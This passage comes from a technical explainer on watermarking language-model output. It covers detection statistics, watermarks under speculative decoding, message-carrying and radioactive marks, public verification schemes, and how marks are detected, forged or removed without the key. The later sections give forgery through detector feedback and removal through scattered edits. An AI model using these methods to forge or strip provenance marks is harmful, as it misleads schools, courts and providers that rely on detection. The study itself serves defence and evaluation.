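| textGrain, OpenAI's method for drafting | 89% ± 4 | 84% ± 6 | 2.61 |
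| TextSeal2 | 91% ± 2 | 89% ± 1 | 2.74 |

AutoMark's copula and TextSeal2 are statistically identical without drafting, so the 29-point gap between them with drafting comes entirely from how they choose the last token of each round.

TextSeal2's 5-point advantage over OpenAI's own method is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1 to 11. With TextSeal's refined detector, which gives more weight to uncertain tokens, the two schemes detected 95% and 96% at roughly similar variety. The difference in speed is clearer, as OpenAI's method produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Sander and colleagues did not measure how much time this would add on a real server. Their drafting software handled one answer at a time and ran three times slower than ordinary generation.

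The 50% figure for SynthID-Text is not an estimate for Gemini or Claude. Meta used a simple test that combines the scores for both keys, whereas Dathathri and colleagues trained a neural network to score the text. The comparison also leaves out the keyed coin of He and colleagues, which would help a detector choose between the keys.

On competition mathematics problems, the models produced about 5.4 tokens per round, almost twice as many as on everyday questions. But even with 2,048 tokens, TextSeal2 detected only 41% of answers, the most of any scheme tested. Predictable text has few plausible next tokens, which makes it easier for the small model to draft but leaves fewer choices for the watermark to influence.

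### Where to apply a filter

A filter has to act on the large model's distribution before the acceptance test, because a filter that acts only on the small model has no effect on the final text. In the two-word example, suppose the software bans "grey" only in the drafts. The small model then always drafts "overcast", and the software keeps it 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the software draws from the leftover distribution, which contains only "grey", so the banned word appears as often as it would without the filter.

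If the software sets the large model's probability for "grey" to zero, the acceptance test rejects every "grey" the small model drafts, and the leftover distribution also gives the word zero probability. The bonus token needs the same filter because it doesn't go through the acceptance test.

The software also has to apply the ban before it calculates the leftover distribution. In the three-word example, banning "grey" should leave "overcast" and "windy" with 50% each. If the software bans "grey" in the test but keeps the old leftover probabilities of 25% and 75%, "grey" never appears, but "overcast" appears only 45% of the time.

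Filtering only the large model keeps banned words out of the text but slows generation. If "grey" is banned only in the large model, the software keeps 40% of drafts, because the small model still proposes "grey". If the small model has the same ban, its probabilities for "overcast" and "windy" become 75% and 25%, and the software keeps 75% of drafts. Hu and Huang point out that watermarks also reduce the share of drafts kept if they change only the large model's distribution.

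Guided decoding benefits in the same way. In the earlier example, guidance changed the probabilities of two tokens from 60% and 40% to 14% and 86%. If the drafter perfectly matched the unguided model, the software would accept only 54% of its drafts. With the same guidance on both models, it would accept them all. The drafter can also use a less accurate estimate that takes less compute, since its mistakes only slow generation. The same is true of a green list's bonus, which also changes the logits.

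To apply a grammar mask, the software needs the parser's state at every drafted position. For eight drafted tokens, it has to compute up to nine masks, including one for the bonus token, and return the parser to the last kept token after a rejection. Guided decoding needs estimates for the same positions, and the estimates for positions after the rejected token are not used.

A streaming classifier should score only the tokens that the software keeps. Otherwise, a harmful draft that the large model rejected could cause the classifier to stop a harmless answer. If the classifier saves time by scoring draft tokens before the large model checks them, the software has to remove the effect of rejected tokens from the classifier's intermediate results and any record of the highest score so far. Several tokens can also become final at once, so a gate without a buffer has to check the whole group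 before showing it.

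## How much text does a detector with the key need?

Most of the detection rates in the previous comparisons are for 200-token answers. A detector may instead get a single paragraph, or a text on a subject that left the model little choice of words. The length the detector needs depends on how much evidence each token provides and how many false alarms the provider accepts.

### Testing for independence from the key

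The detector tests the hypothesis that the tokens are independent of the key. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines unmarked text by this independence. The definition covers both human writing and text from other companies' models, because neither is produced with the key. The detector therefore needs no information about how people or machines usually write.

For Aaronson's rule, it recomputes the keyed value $R_t$ of each token in the text and adds up the scores

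$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1-R_t).$$

A token with an $R$ of 0.5 scores 0.69, one with 0.9 scores 2.3, and one with 0.99 scores 4.6. In unmarked text, $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so each score follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The sum of $T$ independent scores follows a gamma distribution with a mean of $T$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}$. This distribution gives an exact p-value, the probability that an unmarked text of the same length would score at least as high. For 200 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about 247. The green-list z-test works the same way, with a score of 1 for each green token and 0 for each red one.

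In marked text, a token to which the model gave a probability of 50% scores 1.5 on average, and one at 20% scores 2.28. A token at 99% scores only 1.007. Sander and colleagues restate a lower bound on the expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}[S] \ge T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\right)H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole text in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.69 nats. By this bound, a 200-token text with 0.36 nats of entropy per token has an expected score of at least 247, so roughly half of such texts or more would pass.

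As with green lists, the detector counts each repeated window only once, because the gamma distribution holds only for independent scores. Suppose an unmarked text repeats a phrase ten times and one token in it scores 5, which has a probability of 0.7%. If the detector counted that token ten times, it would add 50 instead of the expected 10 and bring the total for a 200-token text to about 240, almost at the threshold. According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, OpenAI's detector for textGrain also scores only the first occurrence of each window, and its sum has the same gamma distribution.

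### How evidence adds up

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, explains detection with coin tosses. If a secret number determines 12 tosses, anyone with the number can predict them all, but a fair coin would match all 12 predictions only once in 4,096 attempts. Each match doubles the odds that the number determined the tosses, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence, so 12 matches provide 8.3 nats.

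A false positive rate of $\alpha$ requires about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ nats. For a rate of 0.1% that is 6.9 nats, so a text that provides 0.05 nats per token has to be about 140 tokens long:

| False positive rate | Evidence needed | Length at 0.05 nats per token | Length at 0.01 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 92 tokens | 461 tokens |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 138 tokens | 691 tokens |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 276 tokens | 1,382 tokens |

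The rule is cautious. With the exact gamma distribution, a sum test that collects 0.05 nats per token reaches the 0.1% threshold after roughly 95 tokens. But a typical marked text only just passes at these lengths, so about half of marked texts would still fall short. Detecting 95% of them takes considerably more tokens.

The evidence per token can't exceed the entropy that the key removes. A detector with the model and the original prompt could compute every token's probability, repeat Aaronson's race at each position, and check whether the same token wins. This would provide evidence equal to the full entropy. However, a single edited word would cause a mismatch, and the detector rarely has the prompt.

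A more forgiving method uses only the probability $p$ of the token that the model actually wrote. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *CertMark*, derive how much more likely a given $R$ is in marked text than in unmarked text:

$$\frac{1}{p}\,R^{\,1/p-1}.$$

For a token with $p = 1$ this ratio is always 1, so the token counts for nothing. For a token with $p = 0.01$ and an $R$ of 0.999, it is about 91. The sum test has no access to $p$ and treats all tokens alike. If the model has to choose between two tokens, the three methods collect the following evidence per token, in nats:

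| Probability of the likelier token | Repeating the race | Using the written token's probability | Sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.095 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.028 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.0011 |

Predictable text therefore weakens the sum test most. When the most likely token's probability rises from 50% to 99%, the available entropy falls by a factor of 12, but the sum test's evidence falls by a factor of more than 80.

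### Results by length and subject

OpenAI tested textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that the detection rate on psychology texts was about 80% at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400.

The second figure is lower than expected from the first. A passage needs an average score about 3.2 standard deviations above that of unmarked text to be detected 80% of the time at this threshold. Doubling its length should raise the score to 4.5 standard deviations and the detection rate to 98%. The actual rate is lower, probably because the passages differ a good deal and some have so little entropy that doubling their length isn't enough.

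Meta's version of textGrain did better in the earlier comparison on everyday questions, detecting 89% of texts at 200 tokens with a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. This may be because OpenAI's models are more certain of the next word, or because OpenAI chose a smaller entropy budget. The published figures don't show which.

OpenAI's announcement calls detection rates for mathematics "substantially lower" but gives no percentages in its text. The results on competition problems in the previous section suggest how large the drop can be. 樊 advises caution with any watermark test on short texts and mathematical derivations.

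Code has the same problem, because its syntax often determines the next token. Tsur and colleagues found that even in routine tasks, Llama and Mistral models gave the most likely token a probability of at least 50% at more than 90% of steps. So most of the evidence in a text comes from the few positions where the model picked a different token.

Tsur and colleagues designed the HeavyWater watermark for such text. They prove that detection at low entropy depends on how often the distribution of keyed scores produces very large values. An unlikely token can appear only occasionally, so the watermark should make it appear where its score is highest. A heavy-tailed distribution makes those scores larger. In their tests, HeavyWater gave a better trade-off between detection and distortion than Aaronson's rule. Like textGrain, it solves a transport problem at every step, which takes extra computation.

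### Weighting the uncertain tokens

A detector can also get more from an existing mark. TextSeal's detector runs a smaller model over the text to estimate the entropy $H_i$ at each position, then multiplies each score by

$$w_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{H_i - H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}.$$

The most uncertain token in the text gets a weight of 1 and the most certain one 0.1. Suppose a text has 80 forced tokens and 20 that involve the three-way choice of 50%, 30% and 20% from the earlier example, where the average score is 1.78. Those 20 tokens raise the total by 15.7. Without weights, the total typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the text scores 1.6 standard deviations above average. With weights, the forced tokens add very little noise and the typical variation falls to 4.6, so the text scores 3.4 standard deviations above average.

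The weights don't depend on the key, so they give unmarked text no systematic advantage. But they change the distribution of the sum, which Sander and colleagues approximate by a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance.

Mistral's detector, TextOrca, avoids this approximation. It groups tokens by probability, weights each group, and uses a formula for the weighted sum that never understates the p-value. On the same TextSeal outputs, it found more marked answers than TextSeal's own detector. Combined with Mistral's watermark, Keyrings, it found 91% to 95% of 256-token answers from the model ML4 at a target rate of 0.1%. Mistral reports that this combination beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 at a similar loss of variety, both on ML4 and on two Qwen models. Like Meta, Mistral ran the comparison that its own method won.

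### Finding a marked passage in a longer document

A marked paragraph is harder to detect when someone pastes it into their own unmarked essay. Suppose that 256 tokens of a 2,048-token document are marked and score 1.3 on average. They raise the document's total score by 77, but the total typically varies by about 45 by chance, so the p-value for the whole document is about 5%. Testing the marked passage alone gives a p-value of about 1 in 200,000.

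The detector has to test many stretches of the document because the passage's location is unknown, and each test adds a chance of a false positive. A document of this length contains about two million stretches of at least 32 tokens. Correcting for that many tests would require an extra 14.5 nats of evidence, more than the passage can provide.

TextSeal therefore searches a geometric cover, a much smaller set of intervals. In the usual construction, the detector divides the document into blocks of, say, 32 tokens, then into blocks of 64, 128 and so on. That makes 127 intervals here, so the correction is only 4.8 nats. If one of the blocks coincides with the marked passage, the corrected p-value is 0.07%. A passage that straddles the boundaries is harder to find because no single block contains all of it. The detector then looks for other marked intervals that don't overlap those it has found,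 so it can report several pasted paragraphs separately. In Meta's tests, this search still gave confident results when marked text made up only about a tenth of the document, where tests of the whole document failed.

### When textGrain is detectable

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee asked in October 2026 how much text any detector would need for textGrain, and whether OpenAI's sum test makes the best use of it. They assume that only a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens still depends on the key, because the rest comes from a human writer or from later edits. They measure the model's uncertainty by $\Delta$, the probability that it picks something other than its likeliest token. For a fixed number of columns in textGrain's table, detection becomes reliable as the number of scored tokens $n$ grows if and only if

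$$n\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta\,\min\{\Delta,\ \beta\,\mathbb{H}(\Delta)\}$$

grows without limit. Here $\beta$ is the entropy budget, and $\mathbb{H}(\Delta)$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities $\Delta$ and $1-\Delta$. Halving the marked share therefore means that the detector needs four times as much text. The formula also suggests that a larger budget stops helping at some point. If the likeliest token has a probability of 90%, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\mathbb{H}(\Delta)$ is 0.33 nats, so the second term stops mattering once $\beta$ exceeds roughly 0.3. The theorem ignores constant factors, so the real limit may be elsewhere.

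Suppose that $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $n^{-p}$ and $\Delta$ like $n^{-q}$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. A detector can find textGrain's mark if $p + q < 1/2$, and Aaronson's if $2p + q < 1$. If no token has been replaced, $p$ is zero, so in a text of 10,000 tokens $\Delta$ must be well above about 1 in 100 for textGrain and about 1 in 10,000 for Aaronson's rule.

The reason is how much evidence a rare token can provide. Under Aaronson's rule, a token with a probability of 0.1% is chosen only if its $R$ is extremely close to 1, so an $R$ that high can be up to 1,000 times as likely in marked text as in unmarked text. In textGrain, the table can at best put a rare token in the most favourable of its $m$ columns, which limits the ratio to $m$. More columns help until $m$ reaches about $1/\Delta$.

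With a fixed number of columns, the errors of OpenAI's sum test eventually vanish wherever any test's can, but more slowly than necessary. If the number of columns grows with the text and the budget is large, the sum test also misses watermarks that other tests can find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test based on binomial counts of the same token scores. It is optimal in both respects and doesn't need the model's probabilities.

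It is unclear how much this matters for texts of ordinary length, because the theorems describe very long ones. Meta's version of textGrain has 256 columns, which by the rule of thumb above would limit the watermark only where the most likely token has a probability above 99.6%. With that many columns, the disadvantage compared with Aaronson's rule may be small, and replacing the sum test may help more than adding columns.

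### False alarms among a million passages

Suppose a collection contains a million unmarked passages and 10,000 marked passages of 200 tokens each. A detector with a 1% false positive rate that finds 80% of the marked passages will flag about 10,000 unmarked passages and 8,000 marked ones, so a flagged passage is more likely to be unmarked than marked.

A stricter threshold solves this at the cost of missing more marks. If every passage had the same average signal, OpenAI's 80% would change roughly as follows:

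| False positive rate | Marked passages found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 5,300 | 1,000 | 84% |
| 1 in a million | 570 | 1 | 99.8% |

A teacher who checks 500 essays at a 1% false-alarm rate should expect five false alarms even if no student used AI. Testing for several providers' watermarks makes this worse, because each watermark needs its own detector. Running five detectors at 1% each on an unmarked text gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm.

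The false positive rate is also an average over keys, so it may differ for the key a provider uses. If a standard contract clause happens to score high under that key, the detector will flag the clause in every contract that contains it. A provider should therefore test its key on large collections of unmarked text, particularly widely copied passages, and not rely on the formula alone.

A correct detection doesn't establish who wrote the text, and Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". Xiang Li told 樊 that textGrain can't distinguish text the model wrote from text it only polished, because the test measures how the words relate to the key, not which ideas matter. OpenAI says its mark doesn't determine copyright or legal liability, or show whether the content is true. 樊 concludes that schools and media should treat a detection only as a reason for a human to look more closely.

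### Marks that carry a message

The watermarks described so far can be used only to detect whether a text is marked. A watermark can also carry a message, such as the model's version or a user's account number.

CertMark adds the message to the inputs of Aaronson's keyed function. It divides the message into chunks, and the context window determines which chunk a token carries. The keyed values at that position then depend on the key, the window and the content of the chunk. The decoder tries every possible content and keeps the one with the highest total score. For any wrong content, the recomputed values are unrelated to the text, so the total follows the same gamma distribution as in unmarked text. An eight-bit chunk has 255 wrong values, so the probability that the decoder returns a wrong one is at most

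$$255 \cdot P\big(\text{Gamma}(n,1) \ge S\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens that carry the chunk and $S$ is the winning score. If this bound exceeds a chosen limit, the decoder gives no answer.

Batorski and colleagues show that each extra bit requires about ln 2 (0.69) nats of evidence. With an error limit of 0.1% and 0.05 nats per token, an eight-bit message needs about 250 tokens. A 32-bit account number would need about 580 tokens as a single chunk, but the decoder would have to try 4.3 billion values. With four eight-bit chunks it tries only 1,024, but each chunk has to be reliable on its own share of the tokens, so the text has to be about 1,100 tokens long.

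Varying the answers to repeated prompts can reduce the evidence in the same way. Mistral's Keyrings does this by picking one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. If the detector has to try 64 sets and correct for having tried them all, it loses 4.2 nats of evidence, as much as it would lose for a six-bit message.

A message can reveal too much, for instance if a website only checking which model wrote a text also learns who asked for it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* by using separate keys for separate parts of the message. The software divides the vocabulary into groups, uses the first part of the message to choose a group, and uses the second part to choose a token within it. Someone with only the first key can read the first part, but the second part looks like noise to them. On average, both choices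 preserve the model's probabilities.

The two parts have to share the entropy of each token. In the weather sentence from the first section, suppose that "grey" and "overcast" form one group and "windy" and "sugary" the other. The choice of group then has only 0.40 of the 1.29 bits, leaving the rest for the choice within the group. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark, and doesn't identify the user.

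### Marks that pass into other models

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark. Suppose one provider's key favours "overcast" after "the sky was" in many answers. A new model trained on those answers will give "overcast" a slightly higher probability there than the original model did. A distortion-free watermark doesn't prevent this, because its probabilities match the original model's only when averaged over keys, and the training data comes from a single key.

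Sander and colleagues call a mark with this property radioactive. They report that, in tests with reasoning traces, TextSeal's mark passes through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. A provider could use the mark to check whether a competitor has trained on its model's answers without permission.

Such a check can work with a much weaker signal than ordinary detection because the provider can generate as much text as it needs from the suspected model. At 0.0001 nats per token, a 400-token passage provides 0.04 nats, which is useless, but 69,000 tokens with distinct windows provide the 6.9 nats needed for a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the trace is stronger, a detector might flag even short texts from the suspected model and wrongly attribute them to the provider's model.

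## Can anyone without the key detect or forge a watermark?

People without the key may want to find out whether a model marks its text, produce text that passes as marked, or check a particular text for the mark. Providers have good reason to prevent forgery and allow checking, but giving readers a detector can also help forgers.

### What "undetectable" means

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define undetectability by a guessing game. A player can send any prompts to the unmarked model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version, and has to guess which it is. The watermark is undetectable if every player $D$ with a realistic amount of computing time satisfies

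$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Model}}=1\big]-\Pr\big[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Marked}_k}=1\big]\Big|\le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $D = 1$ means the player guesses "marked", $k$ is the secret key, and $\lambda$ is its length in bits. The right-hand side shrinks faster than any power of $1/\lambda$.

A distortion-free watermark can easily fail this test. With Aaronson's rule, asking the same question twice is enough to reveal the watermark, because the answers are identical. A scheme that keeps some randomness still favours the same tokens whenever a context window recurs in a new answer. In the earlier textGrain example, with a quarter of the entropy removed, "warm" has a probability of 79% after one window and 21% after another. This difference is obvious in 100 answers, where chance typically shifts the share of "warm" by only about four points.

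Christ and colleagues avoid this by giving every answer its own keyed numbers. Their software writes each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary, and draws the first bits with ordinary randomness. For each bit, it adds $-\log_2 p$ to a running total, where $p$ is the probability of the bit it drew. Once the total reaches $\lambda$, the software uses the text so far as an input to the keyed function, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each later bit. The software writes a 1 if this number is no larger than the model's probability of a 1.

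The keyed numbers look like fresh random numbers as long as no two answers share the same opening. If every possible opening had a probability of one in a million, about 1,200 answers to the same prompt would probably include two with the same opening. If the openings had 128 bits of entropy, a repeat would practically never happen.

No undetectable scheme can mark answers with too little entropy. If a model always answers a question with "Paris", any mark would have to change the answer, and someone without the key would notice.

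The detector doesn't know where the random opening ended, so it tries every possible end point. When Fairoze and colleagues ran this scheme on text from Mistral 7B, detection took between 10 and 10,000 seconds. Splitting tokens into bits also adds noise, because each token contributes 17 scores instead of one. At one bit of entropy per token, a typical text would need about 1,300 tokens to score six standard deviations above chance. A code with shorter strings for common tokens would reduce that number.

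### Codes that look like coin tosses

If someone changes a word in the opening, the detector computes the wrong keyed numbers for the rest of the answer. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) solves this problem with a new kind of code. Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. This redundancy normally creates a pattern that anyone can see, but the codewords of a pseudorandom code look random to anyone without the key.

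The software draws a new codeword for every answer and uses each of its bits to influence one bit of the text. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the text copies the codeword's bit. If the model gives 1 a probability of 90%, the software always writes 1 when the codeword has a 1, and does so 80% of the time when the codeword has a 0. A 1 still appears 90% of the time overall, and the text agrees with the codeword at 60% of such positions. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword. Edits add more noise, which the decoder can tolerate up to a point.

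In a simplified version of such a code, the key lists groups of three positions whose bits always add up to an even number. In unmarked text, half the groups pass this check by chance. If each bit of a marked text has a 10% chance of being wrong, 76% of the groups pass. At a 40% error rate, only 50.4% pass, and a difference of three standard deviations would require about 140,000 groups. Tolerating errors therefore requires much longer text when the model has little choice of words.

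Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark tolerates random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50% and random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%, if the text is long enough. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve large systems of linear equations when some of the answers are wrong. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extended the tolerance to a fixed fraction of insertions, substitutions and deletions that an adversary chooses. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) argues that pseudorandom codes are also necessary, in a formal sense, for a mark that is both undetectable and robust. If attackers can query the detector, the code must also remain secure when they can query its decoder.

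### Testing a model from the outside

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that need only ordinary prompts and replies. To look for a green list, the researchers ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits, and they vary the verb and the digit. The repeated digit fills the watermark's context window. An unmarked model may prefer some fruits, but this preference should hardly depend on the digit. If one fruit is unusually common after sevens and rare after fours, whatever the verb, a keyed list is the likely cause. With ten verbs, nine digits and 100 answers for each combination, the test takes at least 9,000 short answers. The researchers estimate that it costs under $3 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

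Someone without the key can test for a scheme that cycles through a fixed list of random numbers by repeating one prompt and counting the distinct answers. In 1,000 attempts, an unmarked model should give 1,000 different openings of 50 tokens. A scheme with 256 starting points would give about 251, and one with 2,048 about 791. The test costs less than 30 cents.

Another test applies if the provider leaves repeated windows unmarked and keeps a record of used windows across answers. The tester asks the model to copy a random string and then choose between two fruits. After the first request the window counts as used, so later answers show the model's preference without the watermark. The preference set by the key returns once the provider's software clears that record. Comparing 75 answers of each kind costs less than 10 cents.

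Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In nearly every setting, the median result identified the right family of watermark and did not flag unmarked models. The exceptions were two of the eight green-list settings on Qwen2-7B, where the test missed the watermark. On GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the lowest p-value was 0.135, so the tests found no evidence of a watermark from any of the three families.

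Google released SynthID-Text after the first version of the study. The green-list test detected the watermark on Gemma-7B, an open Google model, when the repeated digits exactly filled the window. The test found no watermark in text from Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, which matched Google's account of where it used SynthID-Text at the time. Gemini and Claude now both use SynthID-Text, so the same kind of test should in principle work on them.

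Simple countermeasures often fail. The test still found green lists when the software picked one of three keys at random for each answer, or left every second answer unmarked. More keys would help: with 64, the 29-point preference for "warm" in the textGrain example would typically shrink to less than four points, which is within the chance variation of 100 answers. Gloaguen and colleagues considered the scheme by Christ and colleagues not yet practical. They tried a version of Aaronson's rule that borrows the random opening from that scheme, which hid the mark better but weakened it.

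### Learning the rule and forging the mark

A forger needs much more information than someone who only wants to know whether a mark exists, but doesn't need every green list. In the earlier example with γ = 0.25, a 200-token text needed 25 more green tokens than chance provides. A forger who could pick a green token at one position in six, and left the rest to chance, would reach that on average. Common words make up much of any text, so knowing the green lists that follow them could be enough.

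Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in 2024 that outsiders can learn enough from marked texts to help them forge and remove several watermarks that change the model's probabilities. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, this kind of attack takes far more queries than their tests do, and some versions require knowing the watermark's settings. A long context window makes the watermark harder to learn, and an undetectable watermark leaves no pattern that an outsider could feasibly learn. Being distortion-free does not guarantee this, as the textGrain example shows.

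Someone with access to a detector can forge a watermark without learning its rule. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using the detector's feedback to write marked text without the key. The test used a small Qwen model to generate 1,000 texts for each of three green-list schemes, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. All the texts passed for two schemes, and 90.2% for the third. Each forgery took about 450 to 530 queries for 300 scored tokens. For VOW, the paper's own scheme, the forged texts had a perplexity of 5.7, compared with 5.2 for ordinary marked text. These results depend on a detector that reveals the colour of individual tokens, either directly or through small differences between its answers.

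Undetectability doesn't prevent a forger from editing a genuine answer, either. If a mark survives small changes, somebody can insert "not" into a marked sentence, reverse its meaning and still get a positive result from the detector. A provider that wants a mark to survive editing therefore has to accept that the detector will attribute some altered texts to its model.

When people use marks as evidence, forgery can do more harm than removal. A forged mark produces a positive result that may persuade a court or a university, while removing a mark only produces a negative result, which doesn't prove that a human wrote the text. A low false positive rate doesn't protect against forgery, because it describes text written independently of the key, and a forger uses traces the key leaves in marked text. A forger could discredit a provider by marking harmful text that its model never wrote. Fairoze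 and colleagues add that someone could flood the internet with falsely marked text until nobody trusts the detector.

### Ways to let others check

In the simplest arrangement, the provider runs a secret detector behind an API. The detector can use the full strength of the watermark, and the provider can limit queries and give only coarse answers. But users have to send their text to the provider and trust the result. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know whether an AI wrote a medical summary but doesn't want to share the summary. They also point out that a provider accused in court of generating a text has an interest in the detector's answer.

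Publishing the secret key would let anyone forge the mark, so Fairoze and colleagues use a digital signature, which only the provider can create but anyone can verify. The model first writes a short stretch of text, and their software signs a hash of it. The signature has 328 bits, or 360 with error correction. The software embeds it by resampling each following block of 16 or 32 characters until the block's hash matches the next one or two bits of the signature. Embedding the whole signature takes roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and verifying it takes about a hundredth of a second if the starting point is known.

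The proof against forgery guarantees only that any text that passes verification shares a run of characters of a certain length with a genuine marked text. This is weaker than readers may expect from the word "signature". The tested settings use runs of 16 characters, the length of "Once upon a time", or 32. A provider can require a longer run, but the mark then takes up more text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also uses separate keys for marking and checking, and its definition of robustness covers texts that stay close to the original.

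Tests have produced conflicting results on how much the signature harms quality. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate news articles continued by Mistral 7B, and found no clear difference from unmarked text. Luan and colleagues tested the same scheme on small Qwen models and found that perplexity rose from 5.1 to 1,885, while the share of school maths problems answered correctly fell from 81% to 1.4%. One reason may be that Fairoze and colleagues' software doesn't let the model stop until the signature is complete, which suits a long article much better than a short solution.

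A provider can also publish one of two keys. In TextSeal2, Sander and colleagues combine the keyed values of both keys to pick the tokens. The public key's values alone correlate less with the combined values, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the public test needs at least roughly twice as much text as the full detector. A provider could give each of several verifiers a separate key, but with ten keys, a test with one key would need at least about ten times as much text as the full detector. Anyone can forge the public signal. The provider can detect such a forgery with the private key, because the forged text matches only the public key, but users then have to trust the provider again.

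VOW keeps the key with the provider without revealing the text to it. The user's software lists each distinct pair of context window and token, then turns each pair into a number $h$ in a large mathematical group. It picks a secret random exponent $r$ and sends $h^r$. The service raises this to the power of its key $k$, and the user's software removes $r$:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; h^{r} \;\longrightarrow\; h^{rk} \;\longrightarrow\; \left(h^{rk}\right)^{1/r} = h^{k}.$$

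In a toy version with remainders after division by 23, let $h = 3$, $r = 4$ and $k = 5$. The user sends 12, the remainder of $3^4$, and the service raises it to the fifth power and returns the remainder, 18. Raising 18 to the third power undoes the exponent 4 and gives 13, which is also the remainder of $3^5$. The service has seen only 12, and the user has learned the result for this pair but not the key. With the much larger groups used in practice, nobody can feasibly work out the key from such results.

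The user's software hashes the result to check whether the token is green, counts the green tokens and calculates the p-value itself. The service also has to prove that it used the key it committed to in a signed public record, so it can refuse to answer but can't pass off a false result. The user can later show the text and the record of the exchange to a third party, who can check the result without the provider's help.

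VOW detected 93.6% of marked 100-token texts and 99.4% of 200-token texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It flagged 6 of a million unmarked texts. The mark is an ordinary green list with δ = 3, so it lowers text quality as other green lists do. Perplexity rose from 5.1 to 6.7, and accuracy on the maths problems fell from 81% to 78%. With 32 texts in a batch, generation took 80 milliseconds per token, compared with 33 without a mark and 41 with a simple green list. Each check transfers about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains.

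| Arrangement | What the provider learns | Can the user verify the result? | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret detector | The whole text | No | None |
| Public signature | Nothing | Yes | About 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per signature |
| Published second key | Nothing from the public test | Yes, for the public test | At least about twice as much text for the public test |
| VOW | Number of distinct pairs, account and timing | Yes | Little or none compared with a secret green-list detector |

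VOW works only with green lists in which each token's colour is set separately, so it doesn't fit SynthID-Text or textGrain as they stand. Its privacy also makes forgery through feedback harder to stop, because the service can't see that someone is sending nearly identical texts. The service could still limit the number of small requests from each account, because an honest user can send all the pairs in one batch, whereas each forgery in the VOW test took about 450 separate requests.

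## Can a watermark be removed while the text stays good?

Removing a watermark, unlike forging one, doesn't require learning anything about the key, because any change made without regard to the key weakens the link between the text and the key. It is harder to weaken that link enough to remove the watermark while keeping the text good enough to use.

### How far one edit reaches

In most watermarks now in use, a token's score depends on that token and the $k$ tokens before it. Changing one token therefore spoils up to $k+1$ scores, its own and those of the next $k$ tokens. A spoiled score is random, like a score in unmarked text, so it may still be high.

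Suppose that an editor changes each token with probability $r$, independently of the others. A score survives only if all $k+1$ tokens behind it survive, which has the probability

$$(1-r)^{k+1}.$$

With $k = 3$ and a quarter of the tokens changed, this is $0.75^4$, or about 0.32. The editor has kept 75% of the tokens, but only 32% of the scores still depend on the key. Other windows give the following shares of surviving scores:

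| Context window | 10% of tokens changed | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a fixed green list) | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 token | 81% | 56% | 25% |
| 3 tokens | 66% | 32% | 6% |
| 4 tokens (SynthID-Text's documented example) | 59% | 24% | 3% |

Scattered edits damage a watermark more than the same number of consecutive edits. If each token's score depends on that token and the three before it, replacing 50 consecutive tokens in a 200-token text destroys 53 scores, and about 74% survive. Replacing 50 tokens at random leaves 32%.

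The text's lead over unmarked text shrinks in proportion to the share of its scores that survive, while the chance variation stays about the same. If 32% survive, a text that scored 6 standard deviations above average falls to about 1.9. The detector then needs about ten times as much text, by the inverse-square rule that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derived for textGrain.

Their theorems also suggest how much editing would defeat any detector. In text that leaves the model plenty of choice, the share of watermarked text that survives editing must be well above $1/\sqrt{n}$ for detection, where $n$ is the number of tokens. That threshold is 5% for 400 tokens and 1% for 10,000. It is higher for predictable text. If the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, the threshold for 10,000 tokens is about 3% under Aaronson's rule and 10% under textGrain with a small, fixed number of columns.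 These figures ignore constant factors, so they give only the order of magnitude.

### Changing some of the words

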